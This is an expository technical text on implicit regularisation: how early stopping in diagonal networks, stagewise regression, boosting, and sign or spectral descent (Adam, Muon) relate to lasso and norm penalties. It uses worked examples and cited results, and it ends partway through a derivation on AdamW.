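Berthier's condition holds whenever no lasso coefficient moves back towards zero. It always holds for two predictors of equal variance but may fail if their variances differ. In a version of an example by Pesme and Flammarion, the matrix XᵀX/n has diagonal entries 1 and 0.1 and off-diagonal entries 0.2, and the best fit is (−0.2, 2). The first predictor initially gets a positive coefficient because it captures part of the second's effect. The network's coefficients jump to (0.2, 0) at τ = 5, to (0, 1.6) at τ ≈ 6.7 and to (−0.2, 2) at τ ≈ 23.3.

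On the lasso path, the first coefficient returns to zero at τ ≈ 8.3, but in the network's average it stays positive until τ = 25. Even so, the average's lasso objective is never more than about 1.6% above the minimum (with the loss of the best fit set to zero). From τ = 25 onwards, the average and the lasso solution coincide again.

For the general case, Berthier proves that the excess in the lasso objective, without an explicit penalty, is at most

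C(√z/τ + z/τ²)

in the limit of small α. Here z measures how far the coefficients of τ times the lasso solution have moved back towards zero so far, with later movements counting more. The bound rises when this happens and then decays. The constant C depends on the data and the starting weights, and the theorem gives no value for it, so the bound describes the shape of the error better than its size.

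Berthier also simulated regression problems with three examples, four parameters and independent normal data. The condition held in 76% of 1,000 random problems. With α about 0.003, the averaged coefficients resembled the lasso path in all four problems plotted, including two that violated the condition. The lasso objective was less than 4% above its minimum, and the excess was about a tenth as large in the two problems that met the condition. These problems are too small to show how often the condition holds with hundreds of correlated predictors.

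### Stopping without averaging

Early stopping usually keeps the current weights, not an average. The current coefficients are then close to a least-squares fit on the active predictors, without the shrinkage of the lasso. Whether this is an advantage depends on the signal strength.

Vaškevičius, Kanade and Rebeschini (2019), in *Implicit Regularization for Optimal Sparse Recovery*, had already found that t/log(1/α) corresponds to 1/λ. They also found that the network fitted one coefficient at a time during training, while the lasso path tended to fit all of them at once. Berthier's result explains this difference, because averaging smooths the jumps.

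With uncorrelated predictors of variance 1, we can estimate when to stop. A true coefficient switches on at about τ = 1/|θᵢ|. Once the signal is fitted, the gradient for an irrelevant predictor contains only noise, and the largest of d such gradients is about σ√(2 log(d)/n). The first irrelevant predictor therefore switches on no earlier than about

τ = √(n/(2 log d))/σ

For n = 1,000, d = 10,000 and σ = 1, this is about 7.4, so training can recover true coefficients larger than about 0.14 before it begins to fit noise.

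Vaškevičius and colleagues prove that if k true coefficients are nonzero and all of them are large enough, the squared error of the stopped coefficients is of order σ²k log(k)/n, which does not depend on d. When some of them are weaker, the error is of order σ²k log(d)/n, similar to the guarantee for the lasso. In their simulations with a strong signal, the stopped network eventually matched least squares with the correct predictors known in advance, while the lasso showed no such improvement. The guarantees require the coefficients to start very close to zero and the predictors in every small group to be almost uncorrelated.

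### Matching solutions at equal training error

Another way to compare the two paths is to pair solutions that fit the training data equally well, ignoring time. Kur, Rugina and colleagues (2026) do this in *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation*, a study of grokking, where a model predicts new data poorly long after fitting its training data, then suddenly improves.

They trained diagonal networks with 4,000 coefficients, about a tenth of them nonzero, on 2,000 examples with little noise. The starting weights ranged from 0.16 to 1.6. For each starting scale, they minimised the loss plus the corresponding hyperbolic entropy penalty at ten penalty strengths. At every starting scale, stopped and penalised solutions with equal training error had nearly the same error in the coefficients. The loss was the root mean squared error, but gradient flow follows the same path on it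 as on the mean squared error, at a different speed.

The match was found by experiment and has not been proved, and two solutions can have the same error and still differ. When the starting weights are tiny, the match fails on some problems. With the two correlated predictors, the network passes through (2.9, 0), while the lasso solution with the same training loss is (1.78, 0.78). The network's solution is more than four times as far from (2, 1) as the lasso's. The starting weights in the experiment, the smallest of which was 0.16, were too large to produce such sharp jumps.

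The paper also identifies problems in which stopping just short of a perfect fit leaves a noticeably larger error in the coefficients. Its theory covers solutions penalised with the norm ‖θ‖ᵣ for r between 1 and 2. If the target is sparse enough and there are many more parameters than examples, the last small reduction in training error lowers the coefficient error more when r is closer to 1. But with noisy data and r exactly 1, a near-perfect fit is better than a perfect one. Diagonal networks followed a similar pattern in a further experiment with 10,000 coefficients, where late training helped more if the initialisation was smaller or the target sparser.

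### Starting from a pretrained model

Fine-tuning continues training from a model that has learned a related task. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that starts from nonzero coefficients θ₀, some of which may be relevant to the new task. The difference uᵢ² − vᵢ² is now the small quantity, while θ₀ stays fixed.

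A coefficient that is already nonzero begins with pᵢ at 1 or −1, according to its sign, and the others begin at zero. The first step is therefore a least-squares fit on the inherited predictors that preserves their signs or sets them to zero. To switch on, a missing coefficient must then move pᵢ by 1, and one inherited with the wrong sign must move it by 2. The implicit penalty at the end of training has the same structure:

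- A new coefficient costs |θᵢ|, as in the lasso.
- An inherited coefficient costs nothing if it keeps its sign, whatever its size.
- An inherited coefficient that changes sign costs 2|θᵢ|.

With noisy data, training to convergence would fit the noise. Declèves and colleagues therefore give a stopping rule based on which coefficient will switch on next. Training continues if that coefficient was nonzero at the start. Otherwise, it continues only if the coefficient's gradient exceeds a threshold, set so that the gradients of irrelevant predictors are very unlikely to exceed it.

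Suppose that k coefficients are truly nonzero, that m of them are missing at the start or have the wrong sign, and that the start also includes g irrelevant ones. The stopped solution then finds every relevant predictor and adds no new irrelevant ones, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of examples is at least a constant times

k + g + m² + mg + m log(d/δ)

The squared error of its coefficients is at most of order σ²(k + g + log(1/δ))/n. If k = 50 and d = 10,000, the required number, ignoring constants and δ, is about 120 when only five relevant coefficients are missing and about 3,000 when starting from zero. Declèves and colleagues suspect that the terms m² and mg are artefacts of their proof. Without those terms, the numbers would be about 100 and 500.

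The guarantee assumes independent normal inputs, true coefficients of similar size and moderate noise, and the threshold requires an upper limit on m + g. The rule may also fail to remove irrelevant coefficients that were present at the start, because keeping them carries no penalty. A lasso with a reduced penalty on the inherited coefficients can remove them.

### How small the start must be

The mirror descent equation and the minimum-entropy result hold at every starting scale, and the match at equal training error holds at moderate scales. The jumps, the exact match with the lasso path and the guarantees for fine-tuning apply in the limits where α, or the difference uᵢ² − vᵢ², goes to zero.

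Convergence to these limits can be slow as α shrinks. For the one-parameter loss ½(θ − 1)² at τ = 2, the lasso solution is 0.5, while the averaged network coefficient is 0.44 at α = 0.003. The gap is proportional to 1/log(1/α), so halving it requires squaring α, and reducing it to 0.01 requires α of about 10⁻¹⁵. Training time grows only like log(1/α), so training with this smaller α takes six times as long as with α = 0.003.

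The requirement on α is also strict at the end of training. Woodworth and colleagues show that hyperbolic entropy is within a relative error δ of a multiple of ‖θ‖₁ for all unit vectors θ only if α is at most d^(−c/δ), for some constant c. With three or more weights per coefficient, α only has to be polynomially small in d. In sparse regression with k nonzero true coefficients, training from a small enough α takes only about k log d examples to predict well, while training from a large α takes a number proportional to d. The closer the number of examples is to the minimum, the smaller α has to be.

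The implicit penalty also differs from an explicit one in how it depends on depth. With D weights per coefficient, a ridge penalty on the weights is equivalent to penalising Σ|θᵢ|^(2/D), which favours sparse solutions more strongly as D grows. Gradient flow from small equal weights, however, leads to the solution with the smallest ‖θ‖₁ at every depth.

*Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks under Infinitesimal Initialization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that networks deeper than two layers minimise a weighted version of ‖θ‖₁ if their starting weights are unequal. Each coefficient's penalty weight is proportional to the time that coefficient would need to grow under a constant gradient. In a three-layer network, doubling all the starting weights of one coefficient halves its penalty weight. In a two-layer network, the same change has no effect in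 the limit of infinitesimal starting weights, because the growth time depends only on their logarithm.

All of these results also assume very small steps. *Mind the Drift* (2026) finds that large steps create competing tendencies towards sparse and dense solutions. In classification, the weights grow without limit, and *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) notes that even a very large starting scale eventually leads to the same kind of solution as a small one.

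The jumps may be specific to diagonal networks. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026), in *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, extend the analysis of small starts to mirror descent with other potentials and quadratic losses. For positive semidefinite matrices and an entropy potential, the rank rises in steps, but the solution keeps moving between them. They compare this with matrix factorisation, in which gradient descent trains the factors of a matrix and the rank also tends to rise in steps. They conclude that the diagonal case is a better guide to mirror descent than to matrix factorisation, and advise caution in applying its results to other neural networks.

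## Steepest descent, boosting and the lasso

Training a diagonal network can reproduce the lasso path, but only after we average the coefficients over time. An older and simpler method often follows the path exactly or nearly, without averaging, by repeatedly making a small change to the coefficient that lowers the loss fastest. This is steepest descent with the size of a step measured by ‖·‖₁. Other norms give other methods, but steepest descent does not in general act like a penalty on the norm that measures its steps.

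### Steps measured in a chosen norm

Let N be any norm and let g be the gradient at the current point. If the parameters move by a small vector v, the loss changes by about gᵀv. The largest decrease that a step of size 1 can achieve is the dual norm of g:

N*(g) = max gᵀd over all d with N(d) ≤ 1

Let d be a vector that reaches this maximum. Normalised steepest descent moves a fixed distance ε at every step:

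θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − εd

The unnormalised version also chooses the length of the step, by minimising gᵀv + N(v)²/(2η). A step of size r in the direction −d gives −rN*(g) + r²/(2η), which is lowest at r = ηN*(g), so the update is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηN*(g)d

In the limit of small steps, both versions follow the same path at different speeds, as *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) notes. The sum of the step sizes is the elapsed time t for the unnormalised version and the distance travelled, measured in N, for the normalised version.

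To find d for a given norm, we look for an upper limit on gᵀd and a vector that reaches it.

- **Euclidean norm.** gᵀd is at most ‖g‖‖d‖, with equality when d points along g. The unnormalised update is ordinary gradient descent.
- **Sum of absolute values, ‖·‖₁.** gᵀd is at most the largest absolute entry of g times ‖d‖₁. Equality holds when d has a single nonzero entry, in the position of the largest entry of g, so the step changes one coordinate. If several entries tie, *Rennala NSGD* (2026) shows that any weighted average of the corresponding steps is also valid.
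- **Largest absolute value, ‖·‖∞.** gᵀd is at most ‖g‖₁ times the largest absolute entry of d. Equality holds when every entry of d is 1 or −1, with the sign of the corresponding entry of g.
- **Spectral norm of a matrix**, the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. The singular value decomposition writes the gradient as G = UΣVᵀ, with singular values σᵢ on the diagonal of Σ. The inner product of G and D is Σ σᵢuᵢᵀDvᵢ, and no uᵢᵀDvᵢ can exceed 1 if D has spectral norm 1. *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) gives the solution D = UVᵀ, which replaces every positive singular value by 1. The dual norm is the sum of the singular values, known as the nuclear norm.

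The table shows the first three cases for g = (−3, −2, −0.5).

| Norm | Dual norm of g | Direction of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 3.64 | (0.82, 0.55, 0.14) |
| Sum of absolute values | 3 | (1, 0, 0) |
| Largest absolute value | 5.5 | (1, 1, 1) |

### What the distance travelled guarantees

After k normalised steps of size ε, the triangle inequality gives

N(θₖ − θ₀) ≤ N(θ₁ − θ₀) + … + N(θₖ − θₖ₋₁) ≤ kε

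Stopping early therefore keeps the parameters inside a ball around the starting point, and the norm N used to measure the steps determines the ball's shape. A penalty on N(θ − θ₀) also keeps the parameters inside such a ball, since the penalised solution has the lowest loss in some ball of this shape.

The inequality does not show that the stopped run comes close to that lowest loss. A method that took steps of size ε in random directions would also satisfy it. Later steps can also undo earlier ones, so that the run finishes well inside the ball.

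There is a similar limit for unnormalised steps. If the loss is smooth with constant L in the norm N and η is at most 1/L, a step v lowers the loss by at least N(v)²/(2η). The total decrease cannot exceed f(θ₀) − f*, where f* is the lowest possible loss, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

N(θₖ − θ₀) ≤ √(2t(f(θ₀) − f*))

Freund, Grigas and Mazumder (2018), in *Condition Number Analysis of Logistic Regression*, prove this for η = 1/L. The minimiser of f(θ) + (λ/2)N(θ − θ₀)² with λ = 1/t satisfies the same upper bound, because its penalised loss is no higher than f(θ₀). But two solutions can satisfy the same bound and still be far apart, so we need to know more about the path to show that they are close. For ‖·‖₁, we can follow the path in detail.

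### Forward stagewise regression

Normalised steepest descent with the norm ‖·‖₁ and squared-error loss is what statisticians call forward stagewise regression. All coefficients start at zero. Each step finds the predictor whose inner product with the current errors is largest in absolute value and changes its coefficient by ε in the direction that reduces the squared error.

Forward stepwise regression selects predictors in much the same way as stagewise regression, but then refits all the selected coefficients by least squares, so they jump like those of a diagonal network started from tiny weights. Stagewise regression may need thousands of steps to build a model with a few dozen predictors. According to Tibshirani's *A General Framework for Fast Stagewise Algorithms* (2014), statisticians long dismissed it as inefficient for this reason, before recognising slow learning as a form of regularisation.

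The simplest case is an orthonormal design, where XᵀX/n is the identity matrix. The gradient in each coordinate is then the current coefficient minus its least-squares value. Suppose the least-squares values are 3, 2 and 0.5. The first coefficient rises alone until it reaches 1, where it is 2 short of its least-squares value, as is the second. The algorithm then alternates between these two, and in the limit of small steps they rise together. When both are 0.5 short, the third coefficient starts to rise too.

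| Distance travelled | Coefficients | Largest gradient entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| 3 | (2, 1, 0) | 1 |
| 4 | (2.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| 5.5 | (3, 2, 0.5) | 0 |

In an orthonormal design, the lasso moves every least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than λ. If the least-squares coefficients are (3, 2, 0.5), the lasso solution at λ = 1 is (2, 1, 0). This solution is on the stagewise path, as are the lasso solutions for every other λ. At each point on the path, the matching λ is the largest gradient entry. With step size ε = 0.01, the stagewise algorithm needs 300 steps to reach (2, 1, 0). The ridge solution with the same coefficient sum is (1.64, 1.09, 0.27), which keeps all three predictors.

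The rule λ = 1/t applies to a different form of the penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖₁². The point (2, 1, 0) minimises the loss plus this penalty at λ = 1/3, but unnormalised steepest descent reaches it at t ≈ 1.79, where 1/t ≈ 0.56. So the stopped run shrinks the coefficients less than the penalised solution with λ = 1/t, as in the comparison of gradient flow with ridge regression.

The step sizes may also change during training, but as with gradient descent, the run stalls if they shrink too fast. With steps of size 1/i², the run could never cover the distance of 5.5 to the least-squares solution. *Step-Size Decay and Structural Stagnation in Greedy Sparse Learning* (2026) proves that greedy methods of this kind can stall even when a few nearly uncorrelated predictors would fit the target exactly.

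### Boosting

Boosting combines many crude prediction rules, usually small decision trees, into an accurate one. We can treat the predictions of each possible tree as one column of X and its weight in the combined rule as one coefficient. There are far too many trees to list, but a coordinate step needs only the best one. The algorithm finds it, at least approximately, by fitting a small tree to the current errors, and then adds a small multiple of that tree to the model. In *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression*, Hesterberg, Choi and colleagues (2008) write that boosting differs from stagewise regression only in the choice of predictors, which stagewise regression normally takes from a list fixed in advance.

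The number of boosting rounds therefore acts like the inverse of a lasso penalty on the weights of the trees. Hastie, Taylor and colleagues (2007), in *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso*, recall that three statisticians found this link in 2001 when they plotted the coefficients from a simplified version of boosting and saw that the plot looked strikingly like a lasso path. The search for an explanation led to the paper by Efron and colleagues (2004) that introduced least angle regression.

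### When the stagewise and lasso paths agree

Efron and colleagues showed that the two paths coincide, in the limit of small steps, if no lasso coefficient ever moves back towards zero as λ falls, an assumption similar to Berthier's condition for diagonal networks. This assumption matters because the lasso's optimality conditions require every nonzero coefficient to have a gradient entry of size λ, the largest size allowed. The stagewise algorithm changes only the coefficients with the largest gradient entries, so each coefficient meets the conditions while it is moving. The conditions fail if a coefficient stops moving and its gradient entry falls below the largest while the coefficient is still nonzero.

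A small example shows how this happens. Suppose there are two training examples, one with inputs (6, 4, 1) and outcome 18, the other with inputs (6, 2, −1) and outcome 0. Both paths begin by raising the first coefficient to 1, where the first two predictors tie. They then separate:

| Turning point | Stagewise | Lasso |
|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Second | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 2.25, 0) |
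| Third | none | (0, 3, 0) |
| End | (1, 1, 8) | (0, 3, 6) |

The first predictor is chosen first because it has the largest values and is strongly correlated with the second. Once the second predictor is available, the lasso replaces the first predictor with the second. The stagewise algorithm cannot, because lowering the first coefficient on its own would increase the loss at that moment, so the coefficient stays at 1 for the rest of the run.

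Hastie and colleagues describe the lasso and the stagewise path as two versions of the same move. At any point, both methods fit the current errors by least squares, using the predictors whose gradient entries tie for the largest, and change those predictors' coefficients in the direction of the fit. The lasso's fit is unrestricted, but the stagewise fit lets each coefficient move only against its own gradient entry, the direction that lowers the loss. At (1, 0, 0) in the example, the lasso lowers the first coefficient by 4 for every 9 that it adds to the second, while the stagewise path leaves the first unchanged.

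To turn this into a definition, Hastie and colleagues add a negative copy of each predictor, so that a predictor's net coefficient can fall only if the coefficient of its copy rises. The stagewise path is then a lasso path in which every coefficient in this expanded set can only grow, which they call the monotone lasso. The individual points on this path do not seem to solve a simple penalised problem, and they instead define the whole path by a differential equation.

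The lasso lowers the loss as fast as possible per unit increase in ‖θ‖₁, while the monotone lasso does so per unit of distance travelled. In the example, the stagewise path reaches (1, 1, 0) after a distance of 2, with a sum of squared errors of 128. The lasso solution with the same ‖θ‖₁ is (0.2, 1.8, 0), with a sum of 115. But after a distance of 2, the lasso path has only reached (0.69, 0.69, 0), where the sum is 153. The distance travelled includes every reversal, so a path that minimises it tends to be smoother.

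On real data, the stagewise and lasso paths sometimes differ only slightly. Tibshirani ran 250 stagewise steps of size 0.01 on data with eight predictors from 67 men with prostate cancer. No lasso coefficient reversed direction along its path, and the two sets of paths looked the same. In a study of 442 diabetes patients with ten predictors, Hesterberg and colleagues report that the paths were identical until the eighth predictor entered and differed slightly afterwards. Two of the blood measurements in that study had a correlation of 0.90.

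With many correlated predictors, the lasso and stagewise paths can look very different. Lasso coefficients may enter and leave the model repeatedly, while stagewise coefficients change smoothly. Even then, according to Tibshirani, the two methods tend to have similar test errors in simulations. This suggests that stagewise regression is a useful regulariser even where it does not approximate the lasso.

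### Other losses and other penalties

The stagewise step needs only a gradient, so it works for any differentiable convex loss. Tibshirani credits Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) with extending the agreement between the stagewise and lasso paths to losses such as those of logistic and Poisson regression, again provided that no penalised coefficient reverses direction. In 2007, Zhao and Yu removed this condition by letting the algorithm also take backward steps, which move a coefficient towards zero. Its path then converges to the lasso path as the steps shrink. Their proof requires a strongly convex loss, so for linear regression it does not cover problems with more predictors than examples.

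Tibshirani generalises the method to any convex penalty function P. Each step adds the vector v that minimises gᵀv subject to P(v) ≤ ε. If P is a norm, this is normalised steepest descent. With the nuclear norm, the best step is a multiple of u₁v₁ᵀ, where u₁ and v₁ are the gradient's singular vectors for its largest singular value. Each step therefore adds a rank-one matrix, just as a step under ‖·‖₁ changes one coefficient. This gives a simple algorithm for matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix that is close to low rank.

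In Tibshirani's experiments, the stagewise path resembled the penalised path when the penalised solution changed slowly with the strength of the penalty, but was different and more stable when that solution changed rapidly. The stagewise estimates were about as accurate statistically as the penalised ones in nearly all cases, but Tibshirani left a statistical theory of the stagewise estimates to future work.

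### Steepest descent need not find the smallest solution

Gradient descent from zero on an underdetermined least-squares problem converges to the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, show that steepest descent in a general norm N does not always converge to the solution with the smallest N.

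Their counterexample uses the norm ‖θ‖ₚ with p = 4/3, which is smooth enough that the failure cannot come from corners or ties. The steepest direction in this norm has entries proportional to the cubes of the gradient entries, and the gradient is always a weighted sum of the rows of X. The solution with the smallest norm is also obtained by cubing each entry of some weighted sum of the rows.

With a single training example, the gradient's direction stays the same, and the two forms agree. If the inputs are (1, 2) and the outcome is 5, every step is along (1, 8), and training ends at the smallest solution, (0.29, 2.35). With two examples, the gradient's direction usually changes during training. The total of the steps then combines the cubes of different weighted sums of the inputs, and is generally not the cube of any single weighted sum.

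Gunasekar and colleagues used two training examples, with inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) and outcomes 1 and 10. The end point depended on the step size. Even in the limit of small steps, the run from zero ends at about (0.3, 4.9, −4.1) rather than at the smallest solution, which is about (0.0, 5.0, −4.0). This disproves the general rule, but the norms of the two vectors differ by less than 1%, so the example does not show that the failure is ever large.

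The failure can be larger for ‖·‖₁. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that stagewise regression can end at a solution that does not have the smallest ‖θ‖₁ if the lasso path turns back. In the example with three predictors, the stagewise path ends at (1, 1, 8), with ‖θ‖₁ = 10, while the lasso path ends at (0, 3, 6), with ‖θ‖₁ = 9. Mirror descent does not have this problem because it adds up the gradients before transforming them, so the total is always a weighted sum of rows.

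### Why classification is different

On separable data, by contrast, the natural generalisation holds. The margin of a weight vector θ in the norm N is the smallest yᵢxᵢᵀθ divided by N(θ). Gunasekar and colleagues prove that when steepest descent in any norm is run on the exponential loss, the margin in that norm converges to its largest possible value, for any starting point and any sufficiently small step sizes. They expect the result to extend to the logistic loss.

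With one positive example at (1, 2), gradient descent ends up in the direction (1, 2), steepest descent with respect to ‖·‖₁ ends up in the direction (0, 1), and steepest descent with respect to ‖·‖∞ ends up in the direction (1, 1).

Here is the proof for very small normalised steps from zero. Let γ be the largest margin, and let d be a direction with N(d) = 1 that achieves it. Moving along d raises every yᵢxᵢᵀθ at a rate of at least γ, so it lowers the exponential loss f at a rate of at least γf. The steepest direction lowers f at least as fast, so N*(∇f) ≥ γf. The loss starts at 1, so after a distance r it is at most e^(−γr).

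The loss is an average over n examples, so no example can have a loss above n·e^(−γr), which means that yᵢxᵢᵀθ ≥ γr − log n for every i. The triangle inequality gives N(θ) ≤ r. Once γr exceeds log n, dividing the two gives

margin of θ ≥ γ − log(n)/r

The bound on the distance travelled is enough to identify the solution in classification, though it was too weak to do so in least squares. In classification, the weights grow without limit, so the early steps become a negligible fraction of the total, whereas a least-squares run ends after a finite distance and every early step remains part of the final answer.

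The margin can still take a long time to approach its limit. With 1,000 examples and γ = 0.5, the bound guarantees 90% of the largest margin only after a distance of 138.

The result explains an old puzzle about AdaBoost, the first widely used boosting algorithm, which often kept improving on new data after it had classified all the training data correctly. AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss, and with small enough steps it maximises the margin in ‖·‖₁. Gunasekar and colleagues note that the step size must be limited, because coordinate descent that minimises the loss exactly along each coordinate can converge to a different direction. They also cite Rosset and colleagues, who showed that as a limit on ‖θ‖ₚ grows, the constrained solutions approach the same maximum-margin direction. Steepest descent and the corresponding penalty therefore give the same direction at the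 end of training, though their paths may differ before that. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the margin result to a class of neural networks.

### Stopping before boosting fits the noise

For regression with noisy outcomes, stopping early matters more in ‖·‖₁ than in the Euclidean norm. Su, Li and Liu (2026), in *When Does ℓ2-Boosting Overfit Benignly?*, study the small-step limit of stagewise regression, which they call the ℓ2-boosting flow after its squared-error loss. They consider d independent normal inputs and outcomes that are pure noise with variance σ². If d is much larger than n, the perfect fit with the smallest ‖θ‖₁ has an excess risk of order σ²/log(d/n), compared with σ²n/d for the perfect fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. Increasing d/n from 10 to 100 cuts the excess risk roughly by a factor of ten in the Euclidean case but only by half in the ‖·‖₁ case. The Euclidean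 solution spreads the noise over all the coefficients, while the ‖·‖₁ solution concentrates it in at most n of them.

Su and colleagues apply this result to boosting because, they claim, the flow always ends at the solution with the smallest ‖θ‖₁ if the predictors are in general position. The example that ends at (1, 1, 8) meets this condition and contradicts the claim. Su and colleagues could not have found the problem in their simulations, because they computed the minimum-‖θ‖₁ solution directly by linear programming. Their rates therefore apply to boosting only when the run reaches that solution.

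Their analysis of early stopping does not depend on the end point. Let y = Xw + ξ, where w holds the true coefficients and ξ is the noise. Scale the predictors to have an average square of at most 1, and set

λₙ = σ√(2c log(d)/n)

for some c > 1. With probability at least 1 − 2d^(1−c), no entry of Xᵀξ/n is larger than λₙ in size. The largest gradient entry never rises during the flow, and the rule is to stop when it reaches 2λₙ. Since X(θ − w) = ξ − (y − Xθ), the stopped solution satisfies

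‖X(θ − w)‖²/n = (θ − w)ᵀ(Xᵀξ/n − Xᵀ(y − Xθ)/n) ≤ 3λₙ‖θ − w‖₁

If ‖θ‖₁ is also at most C‖w‖₁ for some constant C, the prediction error is at most 3(C + 1)λₙ‖w‖₁, which is of the same order as the best possible guarantee when only ‖w‖₁ is known. Su and colleagues describe proving this condition on ‖θ‖₁ as an open problem.

The inequality before the missing condition uses only the size of the gradient, so it holds for any θ with a small enough gradient, including one that fits the noise perfectly. The missing condition, a limit on ‖θ‖₁, distinguishes a good solution from these. Where the stagewise and lasso paths coincide, the limit follows because the lasso solution at λ = 2λₙ is optimal, which implies ‖θ‖₁ ≤ 3‖w‖₁. The theory therefore still has a gap for the correlated problems on which the paths separate.

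Su and colleagues tested the rule on 800 examples with 1,600 independent inputs, five of which had a true coefficient of 3. The stopped run matched the lowest error of a cross-validated lasso, even when the rule used an estimate of σ. Independent inputs are a favourable case because the descent and lasso paths should then be close. The guarantee is loose even here. With σ = 1 and C = 3, the error bound at 95% probability is about 30, while predicting zero for every example gives an error of about 45.

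### The missing inequality for steepest descent

For mirror descent, the basic inequality gives this kind of limit on the size of the stopped solution. Paik and colleagues list a version for steepest descent, including the stagewise case, as future work, and no proof seems to have appeared since.

The inequality for gradient descent does not carry over to steepest descent if we just replace the Euclidean norm with N. It would then imply that steepest descent never ends up further from a minimiser than it started. In the example with three predictors, the minimiser (0, 3, 6) is 9 away from zero in ‖·‖₁, but the stagewise path begins by raising the first coefficient, and at (1, 0, 0) the distance is 10.

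The known bounds on the training loss reflect the same difficulty. For steepest descent with η = 1/L, Freund and colleagues prove that

f(θₖ) − f* ≤ 2R²/t

In a general norm, R must be the greatest distance to the set of minimisers from any point whose loss is no higher than f(θ₀). In the Euclidean norm, R can be the distance from the starting point to that set, which is typically much smaller.

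## Sign descent, Adam and Muon

Engineers train most large neural networks with Adam or, more recently, Muon. Adam approximates sign descent, which is steepest descent in the norm ‖·‖∞, and Muon approximates steepest descent in the spectral norm of each weight matrix. We might therefore expect these methods to act like penalties on those norms. Nearly all the theorems supporting this describe training that runs forever. For training stopped early, there seem to be only a few results, all weaker than the factor of 1.69 for least squares.

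### How Adam approximates sign descent

Sign descent changes every parameter by the same amount η, in the direction opposite to the sign of its gradient entry. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient entry g and one of g²:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g and v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Adam then changes the parameter by −ηm/(√v + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If β₁, β₂ and ε are all zero, the change is −ηg/|g|, which is sign descent. The two methods also make nearly the same change if the gradient changes slowly and is much larger than ε.

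Momentum, the averaging in m, makes Adam's steps uneven. With the usual settings β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m responds to a change in the gradient much faster than v. If a gradient entry jumps from almost zero to a new constant value, the first step is 3.2 times η and the tenth is 6.5 times η. Noise makes the average step smaller. If a gradient entry has mean 1 and standard deviation 3, √v is about 3.2, so the average step is about a third of η.

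The constant ε matters when gradients are tiny. The software library PyTorch sets it to 10⁻⁸ by default. With that value, a steady gradient entry of 10⁻⁴ gives a step of almost exactly η, but one of 10⁻¹⁰ gives about 0.01η. Once all gradient entries are far below ε, the update is close to −ηm/ε, so Adam behaves like gradient descent with momentum and a very large step size.

### How Muon approximates spectral descent

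Muon treats each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradients, as Adam does in m, and then replaces every singular value of the average with approximately 1. The exact version of this operation, called orthogonalisation, gives the steepest direction in the spectral norm.

Computing singular values exactly is expensive for large matrices, so Muon uses a polynomial instead. It divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) plus a constant ε, usually 10⁻⁷. It then applies five rounds of a Newton–Schulz iteration, which changes each singular value s to

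p(s) = 3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵

Five rounds bring singular values between 0.01 and 1 to between about 0.7 and 1.2. Smaller ones remain further from 1. For example, 0.001 becomes 0.47.

Gronich and Vardi show in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* that running exact Muon on all of a network's weight matrices with the same step size is normalised steepest descent with momentum in a single norm, the largest of the matrices' spectral norms. In practice, Adam often trains the parameters that do not form matrices, and the combined norm then also depends on the ratio of the Adam and Muon step sizes.

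### A stopped run of sign descent

If training starts at zero and the step sizes sum to t, the run stays inside the box ‖θ‖∞ ≤ t. For small least-squares problems, we can compare the loss of a stopped run directly with the lowest loss in that box.

If the predictors are uncorrelated, the two solutions are the same in the limit of small steps. Each coefficient moves at speed 1 until it reaches its least-squares value and then stays there, while the constraint caps the size of each least-squares coefficient at t. With least-squares coefficients (3, 2, 0.5), both solutions are (1, 1, 0.5) at t = 1.

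The match is also exact for the two predictors with correlation 0.9 and least-squares coefficients (2, 1). The coefficients rise together until t ≈ 1.47, then the first continues to 2 while the second falls back to 1. At t = 1, sign descent is at (1, 1) and gradient flow is at (1.32, 1.23).

Sign descent matches the constrained solution as long as no coefficient inside the box ‖θ‖∞ ≤ t has to move faster than the walls of the box. This condition fails, for example, if XᵀX/n has diagonal entries 1 and 0.1 and off-diagonal entries 0.2, and the best fit is (2, 0). After t = 1.33, the second coefficient of the constrained solution falls at speed 2, but sign descent can lower it only at speed 1. At t = 1.83, sign descent is at (1.83, 0.83) and the constrained solution is (1.83, 0.33). So sign descent, like stagewise regression, follows the constrained path only on some data sets.

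Early in training, a method may lower the loss on the majority of the data regardless of which small minority group is hidden in it. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) proves bounds on how long this phase lasts. The bounds grow more slowly for sign and spectral descent than for gradient descent as the minority's possible influence on the loss shrinks. The result describes which data a stopped run has favoured but does not link the run to a penalty.

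### Decoupled weight decay as a norm constraint

Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step. In gradient descent, this is the same as adding a ridge penalty to the loss. In Adam it is not, because Adam would divide the gradient of the penalty by √v along with everything else. The variant AdamW therefore applies the shrinkage separately, which is called decoupled weight decay. For normalised steepest descent in a norm N, the update becomes

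θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₖ − ηd

where d is the steepest direction, with N(d) = 1. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, show that this is a well-known method for constrained problems. We can rewrite the update as

θₖ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)θₖ + ηλ(−d/λ)

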